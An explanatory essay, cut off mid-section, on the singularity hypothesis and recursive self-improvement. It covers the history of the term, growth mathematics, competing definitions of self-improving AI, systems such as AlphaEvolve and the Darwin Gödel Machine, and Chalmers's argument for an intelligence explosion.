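# The singularity hypothesis and recursive self-improvement: definitions, conditions and disputed early signs

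## What does "the singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition, driven by technology, after which human affairs could neither continue nor be predicted as they were before. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a transition will happen, usually because machines will come to design better machines. For most of its history this was a claim about the future, but in July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs its rival SpaceXAI, both said that the singularity had arrived. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe dated its start to 1 January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in its foothills. These people were not all using the word for the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree. Altman described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, whereas many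 earlier writers used the word to mean a tipping point.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and produce computer code. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work towards a goal over many steps. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests that such a system would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

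### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word comes from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of electronic computing who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about how accelerating technological progress and changes in how people live seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. It is Ulam's summary, although later writers tend to credit the phrase to von Neumann. Ulam quotes von Neumann directly in the remark just before it, but not here, and he does not say which of them chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value infinitely often. If either man meant the term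 that way, he was thinking more of a loss of regularity than of growth to infinity.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), by the statistician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Later writers usually date the article to 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

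Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word with machine intelligence. He recalled in 2001 that he had first said "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest printed use listed under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This concerned him partly as a writer, because he thought an author setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

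Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he gave the idea its best-known form. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, describes a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four ways to get there:

- computers that become superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
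- biological improvement of the human mind.

Only the first is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. Vinge thought von Neumann had been describing normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected fast progress to produce a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*, and changed its emphasis again. He defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly (quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145*, 2011). He based his forecast on information technology improving exponentially and at a predictable rate. Kurzweil also expected people to merge with their machines. He writes in the first chapter that there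 will be no distinction between humans and machines after the Singularity (The Kurzweil Library, *The Singularity Is Near*). Vinge's picture was harsher. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The two men also differed on whether the singularity could be dated. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguishes a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose beginning and end people may dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. He classes Kurzweil's book as describing a soft takeoff. In a soft takeoff, one would expect a dispute like that of 2026 over whether the singularity has begun, and the dispute would not settle the question. A hard takeoff would leave little room for such a dispute.

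### Three schools

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's *accelerating change* school is that technological change speeds up further change, so people who expect the next few decades to bring about as much change as the last few will underestimate it. In the strong form of this claim, change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

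Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate of the *event horizon* school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind that matches a superhuman intelligence could work out its next steps, just as only a player as good as the chess computer Deep Blue could foresee its moves.

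The *intelligence explosion* school, which Yudkowsky belongs to and traces to Good, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then move to the timescale of transistors instead of neurons and reach superintelligence before physical limits stopped it.

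The three core claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. This forecast applies the strong claim of accelerating change. It contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because the forecaster claims to know what a world of superhuman minds will produce. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because the forecaster assumes that progress will continue at its human pace after machines take over the research, whereas an intelligence explosion would make it much faster.

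Yudkowsky does not work through the remaining pair, but these two claims also contradict each other. If the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can justifiably predict a rapid ascent to superintelligence. Of the three strong claims, the event horizon looks the most open to objection, because an outcome can be predictable even when the details are not. A weak chess player cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves but can still predict with great confidence that it will win.

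The writers also don't fit neatly into separate schools. Vinge's 1993 talk contains ideas from all three. In it, he quotes Good at length, calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, and bases his forecast on a steady trend in computer hardware.

### Finer divisions

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine senses of "the singularity" in the literature. He keeps Yudkowsky's three as the main groups, but some of the others matter for understanding claims about the present.

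One meaning is a *phase transition*, a shift to a new form of organisation, which needs no acceleration. In the simplest model, human ability stays constant while machine ability rises linearly and eventually overtakes it. To observers who pay close attention only near the human level, machines seem to make no progress for a long time and then leap ahead. Sandberg reports that the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three successive modes of exponential growth, roughly those of hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The shifts between these modes were singularities in this sense, and another would begin a fourth mode. Sandberg also notes that the growth rate within each mode is roughly constant, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that innovation has been speeding up in recent times.

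Some authors use "singularity" in nearly the opposite of the popular sense, for the *inflexion point* of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and starts to slow. One attempt to fit such a curve to the history of physics centred it on 1925, which would put the singularity in physics a century ago. Yudkowsky objects that this definition implies nothing about why the moment matters. "Singularity" can also mean a *complexity disaster*, in which growing interconnection raises both the rewards and the instability of a system until a crisis ends the old pattern.

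Events that fit the same sense of "the singularity" can differ greatly in scope and speed. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, adds that a singularity might be local, in one system or small group, or global, across the whole economy. It might also unfold on the timescale of computers, of human lives or of history.

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense, which he adopts, falls between these and refers to an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. This has become the usual sense among people who work on AI risk. But according to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to the field, writers have used the word inconsistently and the AI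 alignment community now uses it little.

### Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

Much of the confusion comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, for instance because its value goes to infinity. Exponential growth, on which Kurzweil's forecasts rest, never reaches such a point. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches about a thousand after ten years and about 10^30 after a hundred, and it remains finite at every later date.

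By contrast, a quantity that grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed future date, grows past every bound as t approaches T, because the divisor approaches zero. The table compares the two kinds of growth when both start at 1 and T is ten years away.

| Years elapsed | Doubles every year | Grows as 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 100 |
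| 9.99 | 1,017 | 1,000 |
| 9.999 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | no finite value |

The second quantity, which mathematicians call hyperbolic, stays smaller than the exponential until less than four days before the end. Anyone who compared only their first nine years would have wrongly picked the exponential as the explosive one.

They differ in the strength of the feedback. Sandberg discusses the general equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the amount that already exists, X′ is its growth per unit of time, g is a constant and φ sets the strength of the feedback. With φ below 1, doublings take longer and longer. With φ = 1, every doubling takes the same time and the growth is exponential. With φ = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which gives the hyperbola in the table. Any φ above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor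 and so have a finite sum. With φ = 1.1, for example, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into about fifteen years. This is the reasoning behind Sandberg's main finding that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

In Chalmers's version, processor speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are human-level AI systems running on those same processors. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole series adds up to four years. Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion* and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since a machine can become faster without becoming smarter. He then combines the two by making each generation 10% more intelligent as well. On these figures, the twentieth doubling would finish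 about two minutes before the four years were up, with machines a million times as fast as the first and almost seven times as intelligent. The result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of design work.

Almost nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg lists infinite progress as one sense of the term, but says it has few, if any, believers. The one possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined infinite information in the last moments of a collapsing universe. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop his series, but keeps the name because the process could still raise speed and intelligence far past human levels. Vinge explains in his 2005 notes that he borrowed from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and from physics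 the idea of a place where the rules change.

Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite and will look like a rupture only to people without enhanced minds. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, had doubted that the concept was the best explanation of the change under way. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that his metaphor refers to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which outsiders can hardly see, and not to a point of infinity. He adds that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible. Vinge's 1983 image referred instead to the singularity as physicists define it, the anomaly at the black hole's centre, inside the horizon.

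In Kurzweil's model, knowledge and technology drive each other while computing resources grow exponentially on their own, so growth keeps accelerating without ever reaching infinity. Sandberg asks why those resources should not grow with knowledge too, since a richer and better-informed economy could pay for more computers. If they did, the equations would reach infinity at a finite date. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out growth that fast because he found infinite information implausible.

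A growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date must fail by that date, but it may still describe growth before then. Newton's theory of gravity also contains points where quantities become infinite, and physicists take them as signs that the theory no longer applies there. Sandberg reads an infinity in a growth model the same way, as a sign that some factor outside the model must take over. In the standard example, several researchers found that historical world population closely fitted a hyperbola, C/(T − t), where C is a constant, t is the year and T is the date at which the curve becomes infinite. Since about 1970, long before any such date, actual population has diverged from the curve. The singularity hypothesis therefore should not be dismissed just because nothing in nature becomes infinite, but a good fit to past data is not a sufficient reason to trust a date T.

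### The senses side by side

Historical growth data can help test some of these senses of "singularity" but hardly help with others. Sandberg thinks such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or an event horizon, since neither has to arise from an existing trend. Writers who define the term seldom say how to test their own sense of it, so the observations in the table below are inferred from the definitions. The last column concerns *recursive self-improvement*, the feedback in which an AI system's abilities help to make more capable AI systems.

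| Sense | What it asserts | What observation would confirm it | Does it need machines that improve themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Broad measures of technology and output that hold to an exponential or steeper curve for decades | No; any technology that helps to make technology is enough |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable | Well-founded forecasts that fail across many fields once such minds drive events | No; enhanced humans would do |
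| Intelligence explosion | Each generation of machines designs a better one, ending far above human ability | Successive generations, each mainly the work of the one before, whose gains do not fade before superintelligence | Yes, in Good's version; Yudkowsky's also allows for humans who enhance themselves |
| Arrival of superintelligence | An intellect far beyond the human appears | A system that greatly outperforms people in nearly every domain | No; people might build it directly |
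| Phase transition | A new form of organisation replaces the old | An economy that settles into a new mode, for instance one that doubles within months | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis | A breakdown after which the earlier pattern of growth does not return | No |
| Inflexion point | Progress reaches its fastest pace and then slows | A long decline in the pace of progress after a clear peak | No |
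| Infinite progress | Some quantity becomes infinite at a finite date | None, strictly, since every measurement is finite; at most, doubling times that keep shrinking by a constant factor | Not as such; any strong enough feedback gives the same curve |

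## When does AI helping to build AI count as recursive self-improvement?

Good's intelligence explosion depends on recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term people disagree about nearly as much as "singularity". In a July 2026 note, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, economists at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared how people use it. By their account, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and users of the online forum LessWrong apply the term whenever the abilities of AI models help to improve AI models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserve it for fully autonomous growth.

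Any feedback in which AI helps to build AI is recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the weak sense, even if the AI only helps human researchers. For RSI in the strong sense, the feedback must either run without human researchers or be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) defines RSI in the weak sense as "when AI systems help train their successors". Definitions of this type are too broad. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a technology only has to contribute to its own improvement, the term could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Smiths, for example, have long used steel hammers to make better steel hammers. The claim that RSI in the weak sense is under way is therefore probably true but not very informative.

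Yudkowsky used the term in a much stronger sense. In a 2007 chapter, he described a *seed AI*, "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". A seed AI is a single program that edits itself, and human researchers have no part in the process once it is running. Yudkowsky expected "true" recursive self-improvement to appear only after such a program had reached general intelligence. His chapter is the earliest entry for "recursive self-improvement" in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which collected the vocabulary of 28 publications since 1965 and found that most of the terms were coined once and never reused.

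In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Favaro and Clark apply the term to a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", rather than one that edits itself, and add that AI cannot do this yet. In his newsletter that same month, Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version of RSI from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to speed up in a compounding way.

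### Autonomy and acceleration

The strong sense combines two separate conditions, that no people are in the loop and that the acceleration sustains itself. Good linked them when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues answer that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if an input such as computing power becomes a bottleneck, limiting progress however much a laboratory adds of the other inputs.

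Full automation of AI research is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate. Suppose machines do all the research at a laboratory, and each improvement makes them 10% more productive, but the next improvement takes 20% more work to find. The wait between improvements then grows by about 9% each time, so progress slows down. If each improvement instead makes the machines 20% more productive and the next takes 10% more work, the wait shrinks by about 8% each time and progress accelerates. It would accelerate in the same way if a fixed number of human researchers used AI tools that raised their productivity by 20% with each improvement.

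That last laboratory meets Cunningham and colleagues' definition of *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems are sufficient to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. The definition holds human labour constant but does not require it to be zero. A laboratory could therefore meet it with a thousand human researchers, and having none would not guarantee that progress accelerates.

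Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* gives a less artificial example of how automating research might achieve little. It starts from an estimate by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that individual labs gain about 400% a year in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of ability they get from a given amount of computing. In an optimistic scenario, ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, bring ten times the gain. In a gloomier one, automated researchers raise the yearly gain only from 400% to 480%, because human researchers were already finding most of the practical improvements. In the gloomiest, there are no extra gains, and the machines only reach sooner what people would have reached anyway. Research could be equally automated in all three scenarios.

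Autonomy also comes in degrees. Cunningham and colleagues define *R&D automatability* as the point at which AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost, and note that a laboratory might still employ people after that point, because of regulation or slow adoption. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), splits the matter more finely by asking what would happen if one side left:

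- At *adequacy*, the machines can just barely keep producing without people.
- At *parity*, removing the AI systems would slow a sector down more than removing all the humans.
- At *supremacy*, removing the humans would raise productivity.

Favaro and Clark's definition requires a system that can build its successor alone. A system that reaches what Cotra calls "adequacy" might meet this definition, even if it worked so badly without people that nobody would choose to run a laboratory without them.

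### Five cases

The cases below are ordered from one that hardly anybody would call RSI to one that nearly everybody would. Two are real systems from 2025 with published results.

| Case | Does AI help to make better AI? | Does it run without people? | Does it sustain its own acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | No AI takes part | No | No |
| A programmer with a coding agent at an AI company | Yes, if the code serves research or training | No | Depends on how much the help grows with each model |
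| AlphaEvolve | Yes, by making training cheaper | No; people pose the problem and supply the test | Google DeepMind has not shown this |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, in the code around a fixed model | Yes, within a run that people set up | Its builders have not shown this |
| A laboratory whose models choose, run and judge all research | Yes | Yes | Depends on how fast ideas get harder and on bottlenecks |

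A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can translate itself. Suppose they add a technique that makes translated programs run 10% faster. When the old compiler translates the new one, the result can apply the technique to other programs but does not yet run faster itself. When the new compiler translates itself, it becomes 10% faster too. Another round produces the same program, and the compiler improves no further until a person thinks of another technique. This process is recursive and improves the compiler, but it stops because making a compiler faster does not help it find new techniques.

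A coding agent at an AI company can help with ideas, or at least with testing them. Today's agents write code, run it to check it and merge it into the company's software, sometimes with a person reviewing each step and sometimes with almost no review. OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, the newsletter The Batch reported in June 2026 that many observers saw a large gap between this kind of work, which human engineers organise, direct and evaluate, and self-improvement in which agents manage the whole process. This is a sound objection to the claim that today's agents improve themselves autonomously, but it doesn't rule out RSI in the weak sense.

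Even the weak sense does not cover everything an agent does at such a company. According to the same article, Anthropic shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 to its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Anthropic's engineers estimated that people working alone would have needed four years to make them. A more reliable API is valuable to customers, but it helps to build a more capable model only indirectly, if at all. The amount of code written by AI is therefore weak evidence of RSI unless one knows what the code was for.

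#### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a human programmer starts it with instructions, an example of working code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidate solutions. Language models then propose changes to the code. The evaluator runs and ranks the results, and the best correct programs go into a database that the models draw on for their next proposals.

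The case for calling this RSI rests on one application. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications in a *kernel*, a small routine that a chip runs over and over, used by Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it sped up the training of the models it depends on. It also cut the time needed to optimize kernels from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

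This is a clear but small instance of RSI in the weak sense. A 23% gain in speed shortens the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that accounts for the whole 1% saving, the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved only about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues point out more generally that a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two, whereas some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

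A faster kernel also does not make a model more capable by itself. It does the same multiplication in less time, and Google can use the time saved for more training. AlphaEvolve did not choose the problem, write the evaluator or decide what Gemini should learn. Google's use of AlphaEvolve has grown since then. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for optimising the design of its next generation of AI chips, so AI can also help improve AI through better hardware.

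#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to Yudkowsky's picture because it edits its own code. It is named after the *Gödel machine*, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for all but simple systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, instead tested changes by trial, in a process loosely modelled on evolution.

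The experiment began with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, a program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring so far. The chosen agent examines the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The program then tests the copy on the benchmark. If the copy can still edit code, it enters the archive, even when it scores lower than its parent, because a poor agent sometimes has excellent descendants.

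After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt.

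Two comparisons in the paper bear on whether "recursive" is the right word. In the first, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, so that improved agents never did any improving, and the gains tapered off quickly. This is fair evidence that the better agents were also better at making agents. In the second, the researchers took the best SWE-bench agent, which had evolved using one version of Claude, and ran it on a newer version. It scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the original agent on the same newer model, so the gains were not specific to one model.

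But the language model inside the agents stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script, but they did not attempt this because training such models takes so much computing power. The benchmarks and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents were also fixed. A run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would keep producing gains. The machine's loop therefore runs without human researchers but has not been shown to sustain its own acceleration.

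The design also assumes that agents that score well on coding tasks are good at modifying themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper on a later system, reports a mismatch between the two abilities and proposes judging an agent by how well its descendants perform. Other researchers have made some of the fixed parts editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

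#### The fully automated laboratory

Both 2025 systems also fall short in another sense, because neither can change the standard it is judged by. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and distinguished mainly between *bounded self-refinement*, which improves a system against a fixed external standard, and *open-ended* RSI, which also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers fall into the bounded category. AlphaEvolve's fixed standard is its evaluator, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's is its set of benchmarks.

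A laboratory whose models choose, run and judge all the research would have that freedom. It would satisfy Favaro and Clark, and probably Yudkowsky. Whether it would satisfy Lambert, even with full autonomy, is an empirical question about how quickly discoveries get harder and whether computing power runs short.

### Definitions that can be checked

AI companies use these ideas to set targets and safety rules, so they have had to define what counts. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI defined an "automated research intern" as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. The company says it has reached this level, which is recursive self-improvement (RSI) only in the weak sense. Willison noted that the post never spells out the abbreviation RSI.

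OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this in October 2025 as a system that can deliver larger research projects autonomously. That autonomy moves towards the strong sense of recursive self-improvement, but people could still decide which projects are worth doing. Neither definition includes acceleration.

Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* has a scale for the whole process. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the scale has five stages:

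1. Humans write all the code.
2. Chatbots assist them.
3. Agents write code autonomously.
4. Agents delegate work to other agents.
5. Agents design and train their successors, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop".

In September 2026 Anthropic added a rating of how far Claude leads each piece of AI research. It used its own models to make the ratings. Claude still works under human supervision at the level that counts as leading, so a score of 100% would not by itself mean that the laboratory ran without people.

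The companies also have safety frameworks, which tie specific safeguards to specific levels of AI ability. The versions that three developers published in 2025 address the same concern in quite different ways.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The "Critical" level was recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equated with fully automated AI research. The sign of this was either an agent that surpassed human research scientists or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

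OpenAI's second sign measures speed, so a laboratory whose human researchers have very good tools could show it without fully automating its research. It also would not prove self-sustaining acceleration, because progress could hold steady at five times the old pace without speeding up further.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had separate levels for acceleration and automation. The first covered a model whose use had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second covered a model that could fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also separated the two in 2025, before the company rewrote it in February 2026. It set one threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and a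 higher one at a dramatic acceleration in *effective scaling*, which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency.

Of the three frameworks, Google DeepMind's wording seems the most useful for deciding what has happened, because one of its conditions can be met without the other. All three still require a good deal of judgement, since an outsider could not easily check what a mid-career engineer would have contributed, or how fast progress would have been without the model.

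### What is the "self"?

When one Claude model writes code for training the next, the first model stays the same and a different model replaces it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is supposed to be.

Salvaggio's question is partly about words, but he also raises a substantive objection. AI agents at present are many copies of the same trained model, and he argues that a closed loop of such copies would behave like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. To keep improving, the loop needs varied input and an outside standard for what counts as better. He quotes Chen and colleagues, who write that every improvement loop is "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Such signals exist in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Salvaggio doubts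 that the ability to pass such checks will carry over to the other abilities a model would need to improve itself, such as recognizing that a line of research has failed.

A good reply to the objection about the word "self" is that RSI, in either sense, needs a chain of systems in which each helps to produce a better one, whether or not they are the same individual. Good's ultraintelligent machine designed other machines. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, without any single system lasting through the cycle. Chen and colleagues say that improvement in automated research "compounds across systems, not within one". On this view, the "self" is the whole process that produces AI models, including any people, chips and tests it still relies on.

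That reply does not refute the point about signals. Chen and colleagues found that self-training works where answers are checkable and degrades where they are not, and they cite an influential result that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The need for variety looks easier to meet. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive from their machine, so that each agent could build only on the latest version, it did worse than the full machine, which could return to older and more unusual versions. This supports Salvaggio's view that variety matters, but it also shows that software can supply some of that variety, at least on tasks where a benchmark written by people can be used to identify which of the unusual new agents perform well.

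## What is the argument that self-improving machines lead to an intelligence explosion?

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion comes from a short passage in Good's article. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
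4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, by a large enough margin each time and enough times over.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good never states step 4, let alone argues for it. He goes from step 3 to step 5 with the word "unquestionably".

Chalmers supplies part of what is missing. If people build the first ultraintelligent machine, it will be better at designing machines than they are, so it can design one more intelligent than any they could build, including itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and the next. But this shows only that each machine can be more intelligent than its maker, and the improvements may be tiny. If the first generation gains 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, every machine is better than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21% above the starting point.

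Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and said he was in no position to guess what principles they would devise. That is a fair reason not to describe the later machines, but it also gives him little basis for being certain how much better each one would be.

I. J. Good's best-known line is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". Chalmers's quotation leaves out this condition, but the AI researcher François Chollet gives it in full in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's site. The condition affects whether people would benefit from the explosion, not whether it would happen.

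### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that an opponent would have to say which part is wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
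3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so many supporters make much stronger claims about speed than the argument supports. Chalmers himself wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades.

Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers avoids defining it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

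The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a post at IEET that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk presenting the argument. Chalmers's paper does define them, but only by comparison with humans, and it assumes that some measure can assign a value of intelligence to any system.

#### From here to AI

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a physical machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

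The best objection is that a machine could not do what the brain does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond computation. Others, such as the philosopher John Searle, held that even a perfect simulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers replies that Penrose still traces thought to physical processes, which an artificial system might also use. Searle's point does not affect the argument if intelligence means what a system can do. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make the same reply, and point out that chess programs pursue a goal effectively without being conscious. These replies seem sufficient, except against the view that a non-physical mind steers the brain in a way nobody could reproduce. Chalmers considers that view poorly supported but not refuted.

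#### From AI to AI+

Here the argument depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Simulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, since a more accurate simulation of the same brain is no more intelligent. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, because its designers can improve it or train the system for longer.

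An opponent could answer that human intelligence is at or near the highest level possible, or at the highest level humans can build. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached an upper limit. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing could be more intelligent than a human. It is weaker against a limit on what humans can build, because that limit would depend on how hard the design problem is, and evolution offers little evidence about that.

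#### From AI+ to AI++

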